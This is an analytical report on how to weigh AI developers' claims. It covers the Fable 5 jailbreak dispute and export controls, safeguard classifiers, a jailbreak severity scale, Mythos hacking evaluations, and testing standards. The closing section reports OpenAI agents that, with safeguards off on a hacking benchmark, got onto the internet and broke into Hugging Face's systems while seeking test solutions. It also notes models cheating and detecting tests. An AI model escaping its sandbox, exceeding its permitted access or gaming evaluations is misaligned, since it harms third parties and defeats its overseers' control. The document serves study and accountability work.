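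Sacks wrote in his post that he had talked to people inside and outside government and was giving what he believed to be true. His account is therefore second-hand, and he did not claim to have read Amazon's report. He also had a political position to defend. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Sacks denied that the order was related to those disputes.

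No official explained publicly what the jailbreak had let Fable 5 do that other models couldn't. An official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. That comparison between whole models leaves open whether Amazon's researchers had reached the abilities that make Mythos exceptional, or only abilities that many models have.

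The government could have published how many flaws the model found, whether any were new, and whether officials had run the same test on another model, all without helping attackers. By the reasoning in the previous section, leaving all of this out counts against the claim. But the order came less than a day after Amazon's call, so officials may have omitted a comparison because nobody had made one yet, rather than because it had come out badly.

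Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, answered questions about the order at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. His assertion under questioning that an independent assessment existed is some evidence that it did, but he did not describe its methods or results.

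### The suspicion about a China-linked group

The news site Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported a further reason for the order. According to Nolan's account of the report, the government suspected that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak that Amazon found. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor's source said the White House suspected that such a group had accessed Mythos, and worried that the group might copy the model by reverse-engineering it or training another model on its outputs.

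Those are two different incident claims, because someone could use a jailbreak on the public Fable 5 without reaching Mythos, or get into Mythos through a partner's account without the jailbreak. Semafor reported that it was unclear how the government had arrived at its suspicion or what evidence it had, and no official made any evidence public.

Anthropic answered that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that the company blocks access to its products from inside China. Neither point disproves the suspicion, because the government might have wanted to protect an intelligence source, and a China-linked group can work from another country. But if officials had thought an attack was under way, they would have had a strong reason to tell Anthropic, which alone could search its records for the attackers.

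Anthropic could also have provided useful evidence here. It keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to research jailbreaks. The model had been public for only about three days, so on 30 June the company should still have had the records from that period. It could have searched them for the technique and published how many accounts had used it. Anthropic's post of 30 June does not mention such a search or the alleged Chinese access. We cannot infer from this omission that there was anything to find, but Anthropic was better placed than anyone else to check.

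### Moussouris's review and the experts' letter

Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, is the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report during the dispute. Anthropic sent it to her privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They tried Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, an older line of Anthropic models. She thought the researchers had received the kind of help that software defenders need every day, and that much of the work was manual. She concluded that the finding should never have led to an export control.

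Moussouris is well qualified to judge this. She helped write the international standards on disclosing software flaws, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She said in an article in The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and it could have guessed what she would think, because she had spent years in international negotiations trying to exempt defensive security work from export controls.

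Her factual description therefore deserves more weight than her verdict. The description was specific enough for Amazon or the administration to correct, and both had reason to do so if she had left out something worse. The attack on her that became public was an objection to Anthropic's choice of reviewer and did not identify a mistake in what she wrote. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". The absence of a correction is only moderate evidence that her description was complete, because Amazon has a policy of not discussing such matters and officials may have wanted to keep a more dangerous result secret.

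The terms were unsettled even in her own writing. She introduced the paper as research on "guardrail bypass techniques" and later wrote that what it described was "not a guardrail bypass". She seems to have meant that the researchers got the model to do something its safeguards had been refusing, and that the safeguards should not have been refusing it. If so, she and Sacks could agree on everything that happened in the test and still disagree about whether there had been a jailbreak worth worrying about.

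The letter signed by more than 100 security experts is much weaker evidence about the report. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised it, and it had nearly 150 signatories by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read the paper and were staking their reputations on the order being wrong whatever the paper contained. Many of them also worked with these models, or for companies that did, and wanted access to them restored.

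The signatories did know how AI models perform in ordinary security work, and outsiders could check much of what they wrote about it. For example, they said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could review code in a similar way, and anyone with access to those models could test that claim.

The signatories are less convincing when they deny that the Mythos models are uniquely good at such work. Stamos himself told Axios, in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that only Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous chain of attacks. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at this work, which puts the company closer to the government on this point than to the experts defending it.

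### Anthropic's comparison with other models

Anthropic's strongest argument was a baseline comparison, published in its post of 30 June. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and reported that many weaker ones, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could also find these flaws. It also reported that all eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

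If this is right, the demonstrations in the report gave an attacker practically nothing new. Anthropic had said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without a jailbreak, so someone who wanted that exploit code would have had no reason to jailbreak Fable 5. The comparison also directly addresses the question that officials had left open.

However, Anthropic designed and ran the comparison and had a large commercial interest in the result. It did not publish the prompts, the code, the number of attempts or the success rates. A model that finds a flaw once in fifty attempts and one that finds it every time can both be said to "identify" it. The result also depends on whether the testers gave the other models a whole program to search or pointed them to the part with the flaw, which would be much easier.

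Outsiders could repeat only part of the test. They could run GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 on code with known flaws, but they couldn't be sure it was the same code used in the test. The examples with planted flaws were private. Fable 5 was offline until 1 July, and it came back with a safeguard against the technique. Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners can now test the version that Amazon tested.

A more basic problem is that a test every model passes cannot separate strong models from weak ones. Suppose an old model and a new one both find all ten flaws in an easy test. The new model might also find eight out of ten hard flaws where the old one finds none, but the easy test would not show this. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which are reasonable for checking whether a safeguard holds but poorly suited to measuring what the model could do once somebody had bypassed it.

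Anthropic wrote that the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos. To establish this, Anthropic would need to try the technique on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't, and show that Fable 5 still refused or failed. Its post does not report such a test. Stamos told Axios that nobody could give Fable the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and have it find all the security bugs. He also said that Amazon was not claiming otherwise. He was addressing the right question, but he did not cite a test either. If Moussouris was right about who had read the paper, Stamos had not read it.

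Anthropic's description of what the researchers obtained as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is also in some tension with its own rules. In a follow-up post on its safeguards, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories by risk. It lists fixing simple flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk. But it puts exploit development in the high-risk category, which it expects Fable 5 to block, and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The one exploit demonstration seems to belong in the high-risk category. Anthropic could reply that the demonstration is harmless in practice because even Haiku 4.5 can write it, and that may well be true, but the safeguard still let through something of a kind it was meant to stop.

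### The new classifier and CAISI's opinion

Anthropic changed its language between June 12 and June 30. On June 12 it wrote of a "potential" jailbreak and mentioned only minor flaws. On June 30 it wrote that Amazon's researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards, noted that it treats "bypass" and "jailbreak" as synonyms, and disclosed the exploit code. It still maintained that the finding was not serious.

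Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it said blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. This supports the administration's narrower claim that there was something to fix. It is not an admission that the finding was dangerous, because Anthropic needed the government to lift the controls and the government had asked for a fix.

Because attackers can try more than once, a classifier that stops 99% of attempts may still let a persistent attacker through. If each attempt independently had a 99% chance of being stopped, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9%, the chance would be about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic monitors for repeated misuse. Anthropic also says that the information the model may give in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers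 only the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic does not say how well the classifier works against variations on it.

Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, so she appears to have been right about the drawback. But if Anthropic's figure is accurate, she was wrong about whether a fix was possible.

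In the same post, Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This would be valuable support, because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls, and Kessler later named it as the body that makes the government's assessments. Anthropic would also have taken a risk by misquoting a government body it was still negotiating with.

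But CAISI's opinion is public only in Anthropic's paraphrase, and no CAISI assessment of Fable 5 or public version of Amazon's report has come to light since. Anthropic and Kessler both relied on CAISI's authority in public without publishing a document to support their claims. Readers can't tell whether the researchers were speaking for CAISI or giving their own impressions, or what reservations they had. Their opinion is also compatible with the order, because safeguards can be extremely strong overall and still have one gap. It would help to know whether CAISI tested Amazon's technique before 12 June and what it told Lutnick.

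### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that someone else had claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic had replied that it was not a real jailbreak. After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that it was working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

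An assessor scores the jailbreak on four measures and adds the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may then raise the level but not lower it. The table applies the measures to what is publicly known about Amazon's finding.

| Measure | What raises the score | Public facts about Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker further beyond existing tools, including other AI models | None, if Anthropic's comparison is right; unknown for harder tasks |
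| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets and types of task | It worked on several flaws; how much further it would go is unknown |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs less effort and skill to turn the technique into a working attack | Moussouris describes several manual steps |
| Discoverability | An attacker can find the technique more easily | Confidential at first; public once Moussouris had described it |

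Capability gain matters more than the others because a score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw then would have scored high because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

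On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding was a jailbreak at CJS-0, the lowest level of the scale, and the government withdrew two models over it. An official who believed that the technique gave access to Mythos's stronger abilities would score it high for capability gain and perhaps for breadth. The other measures would hardly affect the disagreement. Moussouris's argument that the behaviour could not be fixed might count against Anthropic, because the draft lists the lack of a near-term fix as a reason to raise the level.

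Anthropic wrote the draft after the dispute, and the draft's rule about zero capability gain clears Anthropic. The rule is still sensible, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is not much of an emergency. Its weakness is that the baseline includes other companies' models. If several developers release models with equally poor safeguards, each can truthfully report that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing to what attackers can get elsewhere.

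Agreed criteria would probably have improved the argument in June. Amazon could have attached a provisional score to its report, with reasons. The government would have had to compare Fable 5 with other models, or admit that it hadn't, and it could have published its score even while the technique was secret. The assessment would routinely have addressed the House members' question about whether other models had the same capability. If each level also came with an expected response, Anthropic would have known in advance which findings required it to withdraw a model and which gave it time to prepare a fix. In their letter, the security experts had asked for something similar, transparent enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate", according to Defense One (2026).

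A scale would not have shown what the jailbreak could do on harder tasks. Anthropic's draft doesn't explain how to score a jailbreak that nobody has yet compared with other models, and officials may have faced that problem on 12 June. One option would be to assign a temporary score based on the worst plausible case and set a deadline of a few days for testing it. Fable 5 might still have gone offline that Friday under such a rule, but the government would have had to publish a tested score within days or let the model return.

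## Testing a developer's claim about what its model can do

In April 2026 Anthropic argued that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release to the public. In June it argued that another, Fable 5, was safe enough to stay online. Developers gain different things from claiming that a model is dangerous and claiming that it is safe, so readers should look for different faults in each claim.

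### What a developer gains from each claim

A developer that claims its model is safe can sell it without expensive extra safeguards, so it has little reason to push its testers to draw out the worst the model can do. The most likely fault in such a claim is that the test was too weak. Claiming that a model is dangerous can impress customers and investors and help the developer argue for rules that suit it. The most likely faults in that case are reporting only the best of many results, using severity ratings that nobody independent has checked, and leaving out a baseline.

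Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks danger claims work as advertising. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports his view that "fear-based marketing" is probably the best way for a company to justify keeping AI to itself. He compared the Mythos launch to announcing a bomb and then selling shelters for $100 million. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) and complained that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, but Schneier has no such obvious interest.

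The opposing view is that claims about a model's dangers reduce sales and invite regulation. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, and in June David Sacks used the company's own warnings about Mythos to defend the order against Fable 5. A company that cared only about revenue would be unlikely to choose either outcome. A sceptic could answer that withholding a model loses little revenue if it was not ready for general sale anyway.

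Both views are probably partly right. The costs make it unlikely that a developer would invent a danger entirely, but they make exaggeration much less unlikely. A developer that has already decided to withhold a model loses few further sales by describing it as somewhat more dangerous than it is.

### What a test result needs before it can support a conclusion

A score alone does not show whether a model is dangerous. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society, and in *STREAM (ChemBio)* they proposed a standard for what a model report should include about tests of dangerous abilities. The first version covers question-and-answer tests about chemical and biological weapons, but most of it applies equally to tests of hacking. The table lists the standard's main items.

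| What the reader needs | What STREAM asks the report to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The threat the test relates to, the number and type of questions, the grading method and a sample question | A quiz on textbook facts passes for a test of practical help |
| Threshold | Which results would rule the dangerous ability in or out | The developer decides what counts as dangerous after seeing the score |
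| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the techniques testers used | A low score reflects refusals or poor instructions |
| Number of runs | Average or best scores, the uncertainty and how many times testers ran the test | A lucky or unlucky run decides the result |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were and how they did, or another comparison and the reason for it | "Better than humans" means better than beginners |
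| Step from score to risk | How the results support the conclusion, what would prove it wrong and whether anyone disagreed | The conclusion does not follow from the tests |

The version and the safeguards matter because a developer can test a model with its safeguards on, report that it refused to help, and say nothing about what it could do after a jailbreak. Small changes to the task matter too. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI testing its o3 model on a published set of laboratory questions that it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended. The change made the test better, but anyone comparing o3's score with scores on the original questions would need to know about it.

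If a detail is too dangerous to publish, STREAM recommends that the developer give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Few items in the table are that dangerous, though a sample question about a pathogen might be.

STREAM grades the reporting of a test, not the test itself, so a developer could satisfy every item with a poor test. The final row also depends on the developer having decided how much risk it will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies, and all twelve got less than 25% for defining their acceptable level of risk. The policies often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores reflect the researchers' judgement of published documents, and a company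 may be stricter in practice. But a reader who has only the documents cannot tell which test result would have stopped a release.

### Stein-Perlman's critique of the 2025 reports

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support their conclusions. He mainly objected to how the companies got from test scores to conclusions about risk. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, but it did not explain why it placed o3 below the danger line when the model had matched or clearly beaten human experts on three of its four biology tests. OpenAI also said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, but one of its systems had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI never said what share would have been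 sufficient.

He also argued that weak elicitation led the companies to underestimate their models. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had earlier scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic had noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain why.

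In another example, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, allowing the model a single attempt. When it recalculated the score with several attempts allowed, the result was about 0.72. This can happen because a model with a 15% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight (1 − 0.85⁸). Allowing several attempts is the fairer measure when a user can easily recognise a good answer and discard the rest.

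Stein-Perlman acknowledged that he had picked striking examples because the companies published too little for a systematic comparison. His critique shows that a reader could not have learned from the reports whether these models were safe, though it does not show that any of them was dangerous.

### What improved and worsened in 2026

Some reports now include better baselines. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected results from a hacking test built by the security company Irregular, which confirmed that the numbers from different developers were comparable. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 also says that the model was only "modestly above" Mythos Preview in developing exploits, a comparison that does little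 to promote the new model.

Outside testing of new models has become harder. In July 2026 several testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they had much less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often share one connection to the model, and its use is capped, so they cannot run large tests. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that models had started to cheat more and to detect when they were being tested. He also said that developers give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side".

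OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April with safeguards that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had not been able to test properly. According to Transformer, AISI had found a universal jailbreak of an earlier version of the safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks. The public therefore had only OpenAI's account of how well the released safeguards worked.

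### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and wrote that it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an accompanying technical post, said that over 99% of the flaws still had no patch and that publishing their details would be irresponsible. It described a few patched ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For some of the others it gave hash commitments, short codes that let readers check later that a document has not changed.

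The post made separate claims about finding flaws and about exploiting them. It gave a good baseline for the claim about exploiting them. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

A success rate depends heavily on the task. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72% of its attempts, nearly always by using the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's defences. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the rate fell to 4.4%. The model was clearly better than its predecessor at this task, but the 72% does not measure how often it could successfully attack a fully defended browser.

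The gap between the models was smaller for finding flaws. Anthropic ran its models on about 1,000 open-source projects and graded the crashes they caused on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. At the top level, where the attacker takes full control of the program, Opus 4.6 had none and Mythos Preview had ten. This suggests that Mythos Preview was about twice as good at finding flaws and much better at exploiting them.

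Anthropic's claim that its model had found thousands of severe flaws relied on an extrapolation. Contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this held for the rest, Anthropic would have found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. But Anthropic had hired the contractors, and it sent them the findings that looked most severe first, so the 198 were probably not a fair sample.

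### What other teams reproduced with smaller models

Within days, the security company AISLE reported that cheap models could do much of the same work. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models the code containing the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight found the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model worked out the whole problem, others got part of it, and one reported that the code was sound. AISLE sells a system that competes with Anthropic's, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that the surrounding system matters more than the model.

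Sceptics cited the result widely, but AISLE's models had a much easier task. Anthropic had pointed Mythos Preview at whole programs, whereas Fort gave AISLE's models the relevant piece of code and, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, hints about what kind of flaw to look for. Fort acknowledges that his experiment does not show that small models can find and exploit such a flaw unaided.

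A reader on social media then suggested giving a model the patched FreeBSD code as a further check. Fort ran six models three times each on both the old and patched versions. All six found the flaw in the old code every time, but in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched code they reported a flaw that wasn't there.

The strength of these warnings as evidence can be measured with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Three of the models gave a warning in every run on both the flawed and the patched code, so their ratio was 1 and their warnings gave no information about whether the code had a flaw. Qwen3 32B gave a warning in three of three runs on the flawed code and one of three on the patched code, for a ratio of 3. Only one model was right every time. With three runs each, these ratios are very rough, but they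 show why "eight out of eight found it" was much weaker evidence than it looked.

AISLE later tried to answer the objection about hand-picked code. Fort's *System Over Model* reports that cheap models scanned the entire central code of FreeBSD and OpenBSD and found real flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes another replication, in which Vidoc Security used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 with a freely available coding tool. These efforts weaken the claim that only Mythos could find such flaws, but they do less to weaken the claim about exploits. None of Fort's models found the method that Mythos Preview had used to make its FreeBSD exploit work, though some proposed other methods, which he did not test.

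Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in June after reviewing about fifteen hacking tests. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was much less sure how the model compared at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations published high-severity and critical flaws at a rate 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

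The software project curl offers a rough check on this, because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Of Mythos Preview's five reports about curl, only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw "no evidence" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Schneier goes further and writes that it is "just not true" that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. The public evidence does not establish Schneier's claim either, since curl is only one project and is unusually well tested.

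### What later disclosures confirmed

At first, outsiders could confirm very little. Soon after the launch, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, could find only 40 published flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers, and only one of them was explicitly credited to Project Glasswing. Anthropic then started a public dashboard. On 22 May it listed 1,596 flaws reported to open-source projects, 97 of them patched (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November it listed 5,087, with 629 patched (Anthropic, 2026).

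A patch is good evidence that a flaw was real, since the maintainers who write it have no stake in Anthropic's reputation. A missing patch is much weaker evidence that the flaw wasn't real, because many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some who could not keep up had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Reviewers confirmed the flaws more often than the model's severity ratings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be high or critical, so only 69% of the real flaws were confirmed as that severe. Agreement with the model's severity ratings had been much higher for the 198 reports in April, which supports the suspicion that those reports were not a fair sample.

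Maintainers were even stricter. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Maintainers may want to play down flaws in their own software, but they also know best which parts of it an attacker can reach.

Anthropic's published figures are also inconsistent. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck found that in September the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger, Anthropic's list of individual findings, marked only 202 as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that in November the dashboard showed 629 and the ledger 217. Maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it, which may explain part of the gap.

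VulnCheck also stresses that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws it attributes to Anthropic. This is a poor measure of the model's ability. Project Glasswing was meant to get flaws fixed before attackers could use them, so the number would also be low if the project succeeded.

By November, Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings and had published 7,349. Its reason for withholding the rest had partly changed since April, when it was withholding flaws because they had no patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that on 8 October Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000. Most of the claimed findings were therefore model output that no one had manually checked.

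Stenberg's November report on a new batch of findings about curl made it clearer how much human checking adds. Of the 34 findings he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity. VulnCheck links this batch to a new Anthropic scanner that leaves the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's claimed accuracy of 94.2% may still be right for findings that people have reviewed, but it can't be assumed to hold for the tens of thousands that they haven't.

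### The UK institute's test

AISI tested Mythos Preview on tasks that AISI had built, so Anthropic chose neither the task nor the baseline. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

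AISI reports most of what STREAM would recommend, including the number of runs, the results of older models and the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. It notes that the model was still improving as it approached that limit, so a better-funded attacker might do better. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The test therefore lends little support to Senator Warner's statement about classified systems.

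Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. AISI saw the model succeed in three of ten, which is compatible with any true rate from about 7% to 65%. This range, called an exact 95% interval, is the usual one to calculate, and it leaves out rates that would make the result very surprising. At a true rate of 6.7%, the model would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time, and at 65.2%, it would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time.

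| Result | True rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |

This uncertainty hardly matters for the claim that the model can complete such an attack, because the model has already done it three times. It matters somewhat more for the risk. If the true success rate were 7%, an attacker who could try ten times would succeed at least once about half the time, assuming the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures. At 65%, the attacker would almost certainly succeed.

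The uncertainty matters most when someone compares models. In later tests, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time, so this result doesn't establish that Mythos Preview was ahead. There is other evidence that it was, because the newer version also finished a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had finished that one.

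The later result also shows why a report should name the exact version of the model. Epoch AI found that some people who thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 had relied on tests of an early version. They had read those tests correctly, but Anthropic's partners were using a stronger version.

### Models nobody outside can use

Even when outsiders cannot run a model, they can sometimes check what it produced. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a Linux flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. A researcher at Anthropic reported it, and Anthropic says Claude wrote a working exploit. Other experts have analysed the flaw, and one found about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed. Their work confirms that the flaw is serious, but it doesn't show how much help Claude had with the exploit.

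OpenAI made a much larger claim in the autumn about an unreleased model specialised in hacking. It said the model had searched the core of Linux in mid-October and reported 2,300 possible flaws. The system reproduced 1,700 of them and produced 948 working exploits that would give an ordinary user full control of a machine. The search cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 per exploit.

These figures give the task, the cost and the number of candidates that failed at each stage, which is more than many capability claims provide. OpenAI also says it is reporting the flaws to the Linux developers and submitting fixes. Linux is developed in public, so outsiders should eventually be able to count the accepted fixes and see how severe the developers thought the flaws were. The Mythos figures are a good reason to wait for those results, because maintainers in that case agreed with far fewer of the severity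 ratings than the first sample had suggested.

The baseline for comparison is weaker. Hackaday compares the cost with the $20,000 a hacking contest has paid for a single exploit of this kind, but a prize is not the cost of finding a flaw and does not show what an older model would have done with the same money. OpenAI reports that other contributors patched more than 100 other flaws of this type during the ten-day search. This suggests that there were many to find, and that a large total may partly reflect how much OpenAI spent on looking.

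When a developer announces only that an unreleased model has reached some level of danger, outsiders can check much less. The developer set the threshold, ran the tests and decided that the result crossed it, and there may be no patches or public code to count. If the developer delays a release for this reason, that is some evidence that it believes its own tests, since a delay costs money. The delay is weaker evidence that the tests were right, and a developer might also cite safety to explain a delay it needed for other reasons. The developer could still publish the threshold, the number of runs and an older model's score on the same tests.

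## Testing a developer's account of an incident with its own models

Outsiders can sometimes check a capability claim by running a similar test. They can't check an incident claim this way, because a second run would show only whether something like the incident could happen again. Most of the evidence is in logs. The developer usually holds most of these, and the affected party, if there is one, often holds the rest.

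An outsider can start by comparing the two sides' timelines to see what they disagree about, then ask who disclosed first and why, look for records that the developer does not control, and track how each account changes. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Both companies published accounts of the intrusion, and outside reviewers read many of OpenAI's logs, so readers can try all four checks on this incident.

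### The first accounts and the August reports

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. It wrote that an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools without a person approving each step, had run the whole attack. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had told law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible.

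On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the attacker was a combination of its own models. It had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. The agents were not supposed to have access to the open internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said the agents were looking for solutions to the test.

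Two longer reports came out on 26 August. One was OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gave the findings of two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR and Redwood each posted it, but it counts as only one outside check.

### Comparing the two companies' records

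The best evidence that OpenAI's models were responsible comes from 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face first compared findings. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff were investigating an alert from the day before when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems, and that its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service.

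These matches differ in strength. The agents had picked up Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and an unrelated intruder could have found those too. OpenAI wrote only that this match made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The server name has a much higher likelihood ratio, because an unrelated attack on Hugging Face would be unlikely to leave traces of a server inside OpenAI's research systems.

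Until that day the companies had collected their records separately, so neither could have fitted its account to the other's. Their later agreement is weaker evidence, because OpenAI contributed to the technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July and ended its own announcement with a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive.

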